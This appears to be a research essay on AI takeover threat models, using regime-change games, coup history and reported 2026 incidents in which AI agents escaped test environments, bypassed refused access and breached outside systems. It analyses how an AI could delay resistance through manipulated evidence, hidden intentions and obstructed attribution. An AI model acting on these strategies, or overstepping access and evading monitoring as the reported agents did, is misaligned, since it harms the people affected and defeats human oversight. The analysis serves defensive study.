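The 1 − *t* threshold depends on long chains of reasoning, so it matters whether real people act as though they followed them. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). They put participants in groups of 15 and had them choose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of the group chose it. In some sessions everyone learned the exact state of the game, and in others each participant received a private, slightly inaccurate figure for it.

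The participants used cutoffs, and they took the risky option less often when the payoffs made it less attractive, as the theory predicts. Their cutoffs were closer to the theoretical one when they had private information. But the two kinds of session differed only slightly. Participants with common information coordinated better than those with private information, though the gap was far smaller than the one between "everyone could win" and "nobody tries".

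A later experiment by Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino, *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games* (2020), fits the theory less well. As private information became very precise, participants moved towards the outcome that was best for the group, whereas under the theory they should settle on the more cautious one. People who all have good evidence may therefore trust one another to act on it, even without a public announcement.

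These results weaken the claim that a little private doubt will stop everyone from resisting. In the example with *t* = 0.7, some groups would probably resist and win. But the participants played for small sums and had many rounds to learn how the others behaved, and nobody was trying to deceive them. People facing an AI takeover would get no practice rounds, and resisting alone could be disastrous for them.

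### Deliberate manipulation

Edmond adds an incumbent regime that manipulates the evidence. The regime knows its own strength and can secretly spend resources to look stronger. Each citizen receives an estimate of this inflated strength, with a separate error. Citizens are rational, prefer the truth, and know that the regime has a motive to exaggerate.

Such citizens do not know how much to discount what they hear, because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and some weak regimes produce the same evidence as stronger ones. Discounting would work if every regime exaggerated equally. It would also work for a single decision-maker who held all the evidence and could command everyone's resistance. In Edmond's analysis, such a decision-maker with very precise information would see through the manipulation and bring down every regime that resistance could bring down.

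Manipulation works better against scattered citizens as their information becomes more precise. Precise estimates lie close together, so a small exaggeration can move almost all of them past the cutoff at once. Suppose *t* is again 0.7, the typical private error is 0.05, and looking 0.1 stronger harms the regime as much as facing another 10% of the population in revolt. Edmond's equations then give a threshold of about 14% instead of 30%. If the typical error shrinks to 0.01, the threshold falls to about 4%. As the error approaches zero, every regime that could possibly survive does survive, even when individuals give up almost nothing by resisting.

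Manipulation can also backfire. If citizens' information is very poor and each further exaggeration is harder to produce than the last, citizens discount what they hear so heavily that manipulation brings down regimes that would have survived by staying honest. Such a regime would like to promise not to manipulate, but nobody would believe it. For the same reason, people might not believe reassurances from an AI that had already filled every channel with noise.

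When the difficulty of exaggeration is constant, a 1% increase in the reliability of information (how hard the sources are to slant) changes the threshold exactly twice as much as a 1% increase in its quantity, and in the opposite direction. Where manipulation works, defenders would therefore gain from sources that are harder to corrupt, and could lose by adding more sources of the same kind. Edmond's model assumes that the regime shifts everyone's evidence the same way, whereas an AI could send different people different messages. Tailored messages might be more persuasive, but people who compared them would find the contradictions.

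Lukyanov and Makhmudova's *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) assumes less careful citizens, who take what they hear at face value. Its model includes an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda and a group of committed partisans who resist whatever happens. Neither side spreads propaganda when the regime is so strong or so weak that the outcome is certain. A regime close to collapse also refrains from propaganda, while the opposition spreads more.

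In the model, the regime holds back because it gains almost nothing from barely surviving. An AI facing deletion would hardly see survival that way, so it would have every reason to put the most effort into deception when deception decides whether it survives.

The partisans matter more for a takeover. If a share *k* of the actors will resist in any case, and the others know it, the threshold without propaganda becomes *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.7, 15% partisans raise it from 30% to 40.5%, so the resistance that needed 40% of the actors and failed now succeeds. The partisans supply less than half of the necessary force. The rest comes from people who join because they know the partisans will act, so a secret commitment would achieve much less.

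An incumbent can also defend itself openly, for instance by making resistance riskier. Lukyanov studies what happens when people draw conclusions from such a move. A heavy police presence may deter protesters, but it may also suggest that the leader is afraid. An AI that visibly cut communications would run the same risk, since everyone affected would learn at the same time that something was wrong.

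Lukyanov's formal result is narrower than this story. In the equilibrium he analyses, only incumbents strong enough to hold on make the move. People know this, so nobody attacks an incumbent that makes it. A harsher measure hurts the weaker incumbents that use it because it is a greater burden on them, and the model does not show it provoking an uprising. So an AI's open show of force could warn people and still discourage them from resisting, if they believed that only an AI sure of winning would make it.

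### Whether waiting helps

In all these games, people get only one chance to resist. If they could try again once they knew more, confusion might only postpone their resistance. Angeletos and colleagues model a game in which people can attack as often as they like and receive new private information in every round.

A failed attempt discourages further attempts because everyone learns that the incumbent survived and must be stronger than some minimum. After the largest attack possible in a given round, there is a quiet period in which nobody can rationally attack, and it lasts longer if new information arrives slowly. If people initially believed that the incumbent was weak, they attack once and never again, but if they initially believed that it was strong, better information can lead to any number of further attacks.

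Those further attacks do not always have a chance. When people start with a high enough estimate of the incumbent's strength, an incumbent whose strength is above 1 − *t* survives every attack, however much private information they collect. In the running example, resistance that needs 40% of the actors fails this year because of confusion, and it would still fail in ten years if all the new information were private.

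Angeletos and colleagues find that sufficiently bad public news about the incumbent can make an attack possible in any round, so an incumbent whose strength lies between 0 and 1 is never completely safe. Confusion then only postpones the danger until convincing public news gets through. But not attacking also remains an equilibrium in every later round, so even very bad news about the incumbent may not lead to an attack.

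An AI that is gathering power may only need to delay coordinated resistance. Suppose that *θ* starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a month, that *t* is 0.7, and that people treat each month as a new game. Resistance based on private estimates can succeed for the first two months, until *θ* passes 0.3. Resistance based on common knowledge can succeed for 16 months, until *θ* reaches 1. For the 14 months in between, the AI has not reached the point of no return, but people's lack of a shared signal protects it. If the news becomes public in month 15 and people then need two months to organise, they will be too late.

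A failed early attempt also sets resisters back more when the AI is growing. Everyone learns from the failure that the AI was strong enough to survive, and the AI may grow stronger during the quiet period that follows. But a visible attempt may also show the rest of the world that there is something to resist. The standard game leaves out this effect because its actors know from the start that they want the incumbent gone.

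### Where the comparison with an AI takeover breaks down

The actors in these games are equal and too small to change the outcome alone. A takeover would involve actors of very unequal power, perhaps including one that could switch the AI off without the others. A large actor that cannot win alone can still play the role of the partisans. If it controls 15% of the relevant capacity and visibly commits itself, others can count on that 15%. Angeletos and colleagues explicitly leave out large players.

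Resistance may also require only a small number of people. Thirty officials, unlike a whole population, can meet, vote and watch one another sign an order. To stop them from acting together, confusion would have to keep them from meeting or make them distrust what they hear when they do. That is harder than creating the slight private errors that are enough to prevent coordination in the standard game.

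The rewards differ as well. Officers who join a winning coup can expect promotion, while people who helped to defeat an AI would mostly enjoy the same survival as those who stayed at home. Edmond's model shows why this matters. Let *F* be the extra cost that resisters bear if they fail, *S* their cost if they succeed, and *R* the extra benefit that participants in a victory get over bystanders. The effective cost of resisting is then

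*t* = *F* / (*F* − *S* + *R*).

With *F* = 7, *S* = 0 and *R* = 3, this gives *t* = 0.7. If participants get nothing extra, *R* is 0 and *t* rises to 1, so nobody resists unless success is certain. Edmond assumes *R* is not 0, noting that it can include the shame of having stood aside. In an AI takeover, *R* may be close to 0 for ordinary citizens, but not for a head of government or the chief executive of a large AI company, because their own decision noticeably changes the chance that everyone survives.

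A threat to everyone can make resistance easier. If the AI will kill people whether they resist or not, resisters have little extra to lose. With *F* = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, *t* is about 0.03, and resistance succeeds even when it needs 97% of the actors. An AI would therefore want people to believe that it will leave bystanders safe and treat resisters much worse.

For most of the critical window, people would also doubt that there was any takeover to resist. Suppose everyone assigns probability *q* to the threat being real, and anyone who resists a harmless AI loses *t* and gains nothing. An actor at the cutoff then resists only if *q*(1 − *θ*\*) is at least *t*, which lowers the threshold to 1 − *t*/*q*. With *t* = 0.7, raising *q* from 90% to 99% raises the threshold from 22% to 29%. With *t* = 0.9, the threshold rises from zero to 9%. Ruthenis's claim that going from 90%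 to 99% confidence matters enormously is therefore right when *t* is very high, but overstated when *t* is low.

Private doubts could hold back the AI systems in Christiano's scenario of a joint revolt, just as they hold back people. Systems from different developers, with different information, might therefore fail to coordinate. Copies of a single model can coordinate more easily, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. Defenders gain from giving such copies different information and limiting their communication with one another, while keeping reliable public channels open among themselves.

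## What coups show about controlling information for hours or days

Military coups are the closest human example of brief control over information deciding who rules. The plotters usually start with a small part of the armed forces, and within hours or days the rest join them, stand aside or defeat them. If a short period of confusion can be enough to take power, we should find examples among coups.

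### Why officers take sides

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers back the side they expect to win. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who backs the losing side may be imprisoned or executed, and one who resists a coup that half the army supports may start a civil war. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh rejects two older views, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, and that it is like an election, which the more popular side wins.

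Plotters therefore try to make their success look settled. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh said that they first create doubt about whether the government is still in charge, then announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but if commanders believe it, they join and make it true. According to Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*, Singh calls this "making a fact". Plotters don't need to explain why their cause is just. It helps if a general reads the statement himself, because people assume he would not show his face unless he thought he could win.

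Singh tested the idea on a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He also studied the Soviet coup of 1991 and seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, for which he drew on hundreds of hours of interviews. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. In the database, coups led by generals succeed most often, followed by those led by middle-ranking officers and then junior officers. Singh puts this down to the generals' connections and influence, which let them shape what other officers believe. *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, likewise finds that plotters succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them.

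Sutton points out that the pattern may have another cause, since higher-ranking plotters may simply have more troops and weapons. Sutton also notes that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, uses data covering 1950 to 2017 to add a third, finding that plotters who capture the incumbent leader are more likely to succeed. This doesn't settle the cause either, because a captured leader can neither command loyal troops nor go on television.

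The military strategist Edward Luttwak wrote the best-known account of coups as battles. His handbook *Coup d'État*, first published in 1968, stresses secrecy, speed and isolating anyone who could send loyal troops. In the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) still tells plotters to monopolise the flow of information rather than merely control it. In one of his examples, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries' revolt against the Bolsheviks in July 1918, the rebels seized the Moscow telegraph office and cabled all over Russia for support. But they left the telephone exchange alone, and Lenin used it to call up the forces that crushed them.

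Luttwak's plotters need their monopoly on information only until most of the army and civil service have accepted them. Troops loyal to the old government who reach the capital after that are now the rebels. This is very close to the argument from temporary dominance, even though Luttwak thinks force decides the result. In his preface, he concedes that seizing "the radio station" now gains plotters little, because even small countries may have a dozen stations and social media have made broadcasting less important. In a later chapter, he nevertheless calls control of the mass media at the political centre the plotters' most important weapon for establishing their authority after the coup.

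The two theories differ on why controlling information matters. For Luttwak, cutting communications keeps orders from reaching loyal units, so a spare telephone line may be enough to defeat the plotters. For Singh, a broadcast changes what officers expect of one another, so a working line is of little use unless the officers believe the speaker and know that the others are listening.

### Five coups by the clock

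The times below follow the commonly reported chronologies, which sometimes disagree, so they are rounded.

| Coup | Plotters' use of the media | Rival message | What the forces did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 11 September 1973 | The junta's first proclamation goes out at about 8:30 a.m. on a friendly station. Its forces silence most pro-government stations during the morning | President Allende speaks on the radio from about 8 a.m. and for the last time soon after 9 | Army, navy and air force act together from the start. Police guarding the palace leave during the morning, and it falls at about 2 p.m. |
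| Spain, 23–24 February 1981 | Civil Guards storm parliament at about 6:20 p.m. Soldiers hold state television from about 7:45 to 9:20 p.m. but broadcast no national proclamation | King Juan Carlos appears on television at about 1:15 a.m., after an evening of telephone calls to commanders | Most regional commanders stay out. The tanks in Valencia withdraw before dawn, and the men in parliament surrender at about midday |
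| Soviet Union, 19–21 August 1991 | State media announce an emergency committee at about 6 a.m. on the 19th | Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, speaks from a tank at about midday. State television shows him that evening | Some tank crews move to Yeltsin's side that evening. The committee abandons its assault on the night of the 20th, and troops leave on the 21st |
| Turkey, 15–16 July 2016 | Soldiers close the Bosphorus bridges at about 10 p.m. State television carries the plotters' statement soon after midnight | The prime minister telephones a television channel at about 11 p.m. President Erdoğan appears on CNN Türk at about 12:25 a.m. | Senior commanders denounce the coup overnight. Soldiers on the bridge surrender soon after dawn |
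| Gabon, 7 January 2019 | A few soldiers take over state radio before dawn and call for an uprising | The government announces later in the morning that it is in control | The rest of the army does not join. Security forces retake the station the same day |

All five coups were over within three days. The length of the plotters' head start did not predict which ones succeeded. In Spain and the Soviet Union, six or seven hours passed between the plotters' first open move and a rival's decisive appearance, and both coups failed. In Chile, Allende was on the air before the junta was, and the coup succeeded. Five cases chosen because they are famous can't establish a rule, but they show that a government may fall despite an early warning or survive after a late one.

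The content of the warning matters too. By his last broadcast, Allende was saying farewell, and he told his supporters to defend themselves but not to sacrifice themselves. Listeners learned that he was resisting but expected to lose. In the terms of the previous section, this was a public signal that the attackers were strong, which can coordinate people to stay at home.

### What made the failed coups fail

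Gabon's coup is the easiest of the failures to explain because the plotters had almost no troops. They controlled the national broadcaster, and the president was abroad recovering from a stroke. A week earlier, a video meant to show that he was fit to rule had instead fed speculation about his health, including claims that it was a forgery. Despite the public's confusion, hardly anyone joined the plotters.

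The Soviet coup is the best evidence for Singh. According to Orbach, Singh holds that the emergency committee had far more force than Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side then persuaded the public and the army that the committee were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The committee came to doubt that its own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. Here the defenders made the false or exaggerated claims, and the side with more tanks became confused. But the committee had also left Yeltsin free. Some of its troops really did change sides, so it would have had trouble telling a false rumour of defections from a true one.

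Singh told On the Media that King Juan Carlos defeated the coup in Spain with his broadcast, which he made in military uniform with all his medals. The timing makes this doubtful as a complete explanation. By the time the king appeared, he had spent hours on the telephone with the regional commanders, and most had not moved. The plotters had also fallen out. General Alfonso Armada had gone to parliament at about midnight to propose a government led by himself, and the officer holding the building refused because it would have included parties of the left. The coup was therefore already in serious trouble, and the broadcast probably removed any chance of a recovery by turning private assurances into common knowledge.

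There are too many explanations for the failure of Turkey's 2016 coup to single one out. The plotters did broadcast to the nation, but Singh thinks they made two mistakes: they had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which made it less credible, and they shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had used it. Luttwak (2016), in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, instead faults them for not seizing the head of government first and for leaving loyal tanks, helicopters and jets able to intervene. Cook (2016), in *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here's Why This One Failed*, thinks they misjudged how much the country had changed. The result may also have depended on luck. DW's *Coup failure* suggests that the outcome might have been quite different if the helicopter team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier.

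Capturing Erdoğan would have stopped him from both commanding his forces and addressing the public, so we can't tell from the Turkish case which mattered more. The case does count against Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup, since angry crowds surrounded the tanks and, as Orbach notes, all the major opposition parties condemned the plotters. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence their rivals and will have to compete with them, partly by making the other side's news look fake. Plotters who won that competition would dominate information temporarily without having anything close to a monopoly on it.

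Two coups from before the period Singh studied show why some people's messages have more influence than others'. On 20 July 1944, conspirators in Berlin told officers that the whole army had joined them against Hitler. They never took the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels announced in the late afternoon that Hitler was alive, even their supporters began to desert. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and the army's leaders were divided until the emperor ordered them to put down the rising. Orbach uses both cases to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows. Officers had long agreed on who had final authority, so one message from that person could settle what everyone would do. The Tokyo rising still took three days to end, because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

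### What the coup data say about precise information

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, July 2026) fits the game of regime change from the previous section to coups worldwide, rather than relying on case histories, where it is easy to find a broadcast that seems decisive. It uses the Cline Center's coup data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 839 saw at least one coup attempt. The plotters succeeded in 376 of these and failed in 463.

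In the model's first stage, a coup attempt occurs if its expected benefit to participants is positive. In the second, the attempt plays out as the regime-change game with private estimates. Economic growth, income, democracy and the age of the regime help predict the benefit. Population growth and "coup-proofing", the measures rulers take against their own armies, help predict strength.

To learn how accurate the private estimates are, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each coup. Nobody has counted them, so they rely on the dataset's descriptions. They assume that under 10% of potential participants joined the coups its coders called conspiratorial, and that over 90% joined those called popular.

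| Size of the coup | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small (conspiratorial) | 198 | 0 |
| In between | 254 | 305 |
| Large (popular) | 11 | 71 |

If everyone knew the regime's strength, people would join coups that were going to succeed and avoid the rest. Large coups that fail and small ones that succeed are therefore signs of poor information. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed mix of attempts, sizes and results most likely. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in a participant's estimate of the regime's strength is about as large as the typical difference in strength between regimes. People deciding whether to join a coup are evidently very unsure how strong the regime is, even when nobody is making a special effort to confuse them. In the preferred version, the error also grows by about 1% a year, so the spread of new media has not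 obviously made these decisions easier.

The researchers then estimate what would have happened if information had been more reliable by one standard deviation, a typical difference between the countries and years in the data. Across the 398 coup-years with complete data, successful coups barely increase, from 173 to 173.4. Large coups that fail drop from 3 to about 1.2, and the rate of such coordination errors falls from 0.75% to 0.35%. On this account, better information hardly affects whether coups succeed, but it keeps some people from joining attempts that will fail.

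The halving rests on three coups, and its margin of error is more than half its size. That margin also leaves out considerable uncertainty about how strongly people's estimates respond to reliable information. The finding of no effect on success is more reliable but easy to misread, because the improvement makes private estimates only about 8% more accurate. A shift of similar size in the regimes' strength, which the researchers simulate through coup-proofing, has a much larger effect and is estimated to produce 15% more successful coups.

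This is evidence against the idea that plotters win by making everyone's private information slightly worse, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of seizing a television station. The measure of reliability describes a country in the year before the coup, so it doesn't cover what plotters did to the news on the day. The model also has no public announcement that everyone hears and no side that slants the evidence, and in the theory those are the two things that can change the result a lot.

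The success rate of past coups should not be used to estimate an AI's chance of taking over. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that this rate measures how much risk plotters will accept, because they act as soon as their chances justify the danger of execution. If he is right, better or worse information may change when plotters act without changing how often they succeed. An AI would also choose when to act, and it might insist on better odds than human plotters do or settle for worse ones.

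### Where an AI would be worse placed than a general

Coup plotters start inside the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), who built the dataset that most researchers use, say a plotter can be any member of the elite who belongs to the state apparatus. Such people inherit a chain of command, so their soldiers are used to obeying them and may not know at first that they are taking part in a coup. An AI has no rank, but one that officials have consulted for years may have a comparable advantage if Singh is right that generals succeed through influence. If generals succeed because they command more troops, as in Sutton's alternative, an AI lacks that advantage until someone gives it control of weapons.

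An AI also has less to offer potential supporters. Officers can tolerate a government they dislike because they expect to live under it and perhaps be promoted by it. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because people won't want to join a junta they fear too much. An AI that people expected to kill or permanently subjugate them would be far beyond that point. It could still discourage them by announcing that it had won, but it could not count on their support. It would do better to hide the takeover or make it look like an ordinary conflict between humans.

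Human allies would give an AI much of what it lacks. A general working with it has a rank, a public face and posts to hand out. Luttwak describes how Salah Jadid, who led the officers who took power in Syria in 1966, ruled through other people. Most Syrians would hardly have accepted a head of state from his minority, so he appointed a president and a full cabinet to make the speeches and go on state visits, and took the important decisions elsewhere. An AI could govern in this way for a long time. But Jadid's ministers knew that he controlled the army. An AI that depended on its general would have helped a human to power and would still have to take power from him, which would be a second takeover with its own critical window.

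The alternative is to pass as a legitimate authority, for instance by forging a commander's orders. In past coups, the real authority usually found a way to speak within about seven hours. The forger has to prevent that or make the real message look like another forgery. Erdoğan appeared on a presenter's phone held up to a studio camera, and viewers believed it was real. The doubts about the Gabonese president's video suggest that viewers may be less trusting now, which helps both forgers and anyone who wants to dismiss the truth. But such doubt would keep some officers from obeying the AI as well as their government.

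A successful coup also achieves less than a successful AI takeover would. The Cline Center counts a coup as successful if it removes those in power, whether or not the new rulers last. They can lose power in the same way, sometimes within months. Coups show how quickly an organisation can change hands while its members keep obeying orders, but they offer no example of anyone becoming permanently impossible to remove within a few days.

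### Where an AI would be better placed

Human plotters have to find one another and agree on who will do what during the coup and who will get which post afterwards. Luttwak thinks spying on one's own forces is a ruler's most valuable protection, because these conversations can be overheard. Copies of one AI system might need to talk much less, since they would not have to bargain over posts. This could remove the part of the covert phase in which coup plans are most likely to leak.

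An AI could also act in many countries at once. A coup normally leaves foreign governments and broadcasters untouched, so people in the capital can still get news from outside. If every major government were confused at the same moment, nobody would have a clear view of events. The gain depends on how many governments the AI needs to confuse. If there are ten, any one of which could stop it, and it has a 90% chance of confusing each, it succeeds with all ten only 35% of the time when the chances are independent. If all ten depend on the same software and fail together, its chance stays near 90%. Acting everywhere therefore helps the AI if the world relies on a few shared systems, but otherwise hurts it. Foreign governments seldom fight to save another country's president, but in this case their own survival would also be at stake.

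Luttwak's example of South Korea shows the same risk within one country. In 1977, at American urging, the army, navy and air force merged their separate security units into one command to improve coordination against the North. Two years later, after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee, the head of that command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power, and no rival service was left to restrain him. Rulers who fear coups keep such services apart and discourage them from talking to each other, which makes them hard to capture together but slows any joint response. Defenders against an AI would face the same tradeoff in designing its oversight.

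An AI's largest advantage may be that its opponents have to move first. Coup plotters have to overturn a government that everyone takes to be in charge, so they must quickly create a shared belief in their victory. An AI that people already rely on is the incumbent, as in the regime-change game, and only has to prevent the others from agreeing. The people trying to remove it are in the plotters' position. All 198 coups that Baker and colleagues class as small failed. That figure probably exaggerates the difficulty, since a small plot that gains support on the day may not be described as small afterwards. Still, the precedents are poor for a handful of officials trying to remove an entrenched AI in secret, and going public would warn the AI.

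## How long a hidden AI operation goes unnoticed and untraced

People learn of a coup within hours because the plotters announce it, but an AI in the covert phase of a takeover would make no such announcement. Before anybody can warn others or decide what to do, someone has to notice that something is wrong and establish that an AI is responsible. The dates of both steps are known for several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

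### The 2026 incidents by date

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped their test environment and were inside Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July. Their last action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

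OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face two months earlier. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had taken over two user accounts and tested Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Two outside experts agreed that the activity fitted OpenAI's agents. The researchers saw no evidence that it led to a breach, but they thought the probing went further than OpenAI's August incident report, which described the theft of one user's credential.

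On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, after the portal had repeatedly refused it access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered this in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI made the discovery in August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public later that month.

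Other developers had similar cases during their tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests went back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, states that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest may be older. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a comparable admission by Meta.

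A dash in the table marks a stage without a firm date.

| Case | Act | Detection | Attribution | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | Part by August, the rest in September | September for the wider probing | September for the wider probing | Part in August, the rest in September | Wiedermann-Moeller found the wider probing |
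| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | To an AI agent by 16 July, to OpenAI's models on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew. It learned of OpenAI's role on about 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI, reviewing past activity |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July | — (Anthropic made it public) |
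| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | — | — | — | By late September | — |

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI employees learned of their AI's role in malicious activity at RubyGems, a software package repository, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective found it. Other outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki.

More cases have become public since. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited security flaws and submitted a form without authorisation. In November, Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) mentioned agents that had accessed a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*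 says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. If the true number is close to that, the cases in the table are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample.

### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios, staff traced it to agents using the same channel but decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

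The operation was exposed in late May, if exposure only means that someone outside it learned of it. This achieved little, because the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the channel or understand what it meant. The people who had seen the warning signs worked for the same company as those with authority to act on them, and nobody was trying to keep them apart. Even so, OpenAI took about seven weeks, and needed another alert on 19 July, to understand what its agents were doing. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

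The signs also had an innocent explanation. AI models often look for ways to cheat on tests, and OpenAI's staff had seen this many times, so an agent that looks where it shouldn't is easy to dismiss as another example. Ruthenis compares this kind of ambiguity to a whiff of smoke, and here it arose without any deception.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery suggests that this investigation had not found everything.

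### Finding out whose AI it was

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 breach quickly. The agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its systems, according to the company's technical report, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Identifying the attacker took another week. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

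*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August to reconstruct how OpenAI identified the attacker behind the Hugging Face breach. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attacker was its own models.

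Tracing the intruder thus depended on a chance exchange between two companies that wanted to help each other. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, but OpenAI had the records of which models it was running. If an AI operated from stolen computers or through human allies, there might be no company that could recognise the agents as its own. A company that did recognise them might be slow to admit it.

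Resisters would need to find out which AI system was involved, where it was running and whether a person had sent it. Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that an autonomous AI had attacked a major platform but could not tell whether it belonged to criminals, a government or a careless laboratory, even though nobody had lied to them. An AI that wanted to add delay during the overt phase would probably gain more from obstructing attribution than from trying to avoid detection, because open moves attract attention but do not identify who is making them.

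Outsiders could first have detected the activity through the probing on 13 May. The breach came 59 days later and attribution nine days after that, making 68 days in total. This count treats the activity of many agents, running on more than one model, as a single operation. The agents had no common plan in May, so the figure is a rough guide to how long scattered signs can go without anyone connecting them.

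### Why the delays could be longer or shorter in a takeover

The table can include only cases that someone has found. At the end of July, nobody could have recorded a delay of more than 11 weeks for an event in mid-May. The four-month delay in finding the full extent of the probing could not be recorded until September. Longer delays may still turn up, and some operations may never be found.

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide their actions from the company. They wrote their reasoning in readable text that OpenAI could search afterwards, and one remarked that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". An AI planning a takeover would try to keep its intentions out of such records. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents could also read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials belonging to its monitoring tool.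 An AI trying to stay hidden would have more use for these. The 2026 intervals may therefore greatly understate how long deliberate concealment could last.

On the other hand, the stakes in these cases were low, and everyone involved would presumably have acted faster with evidence of a takeover. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June did not think that anyone's survival depended on it. After discovering the Medicare case in August, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the agency about an incident whose impact Australia's deputy prime minister later called relatively minor. It then wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

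But people hurry only once they recognise the danger, and the first signs of a well-hidden takeover would also look minor, so whoever saw them would be in much the same position as OpenAI's staff on 27 June. The low stakes of these incidents are therefore a good reason to expect faster notification in a real emergency, but a weaker reason to expect faster detection. Detection may still improve, because the incidents have taught developers and outside researchers what to look for.

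### How long human intruders stay hidden

There is far more evidence about human intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents figures from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. The median *dwell time*, or how long intruders are in a network before anyone detects them, was 14 days, up from 11 in the previous report. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had infiltrated companies as IT workers. Intruders using one family of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders who settle in devices that usually aren't monitored.

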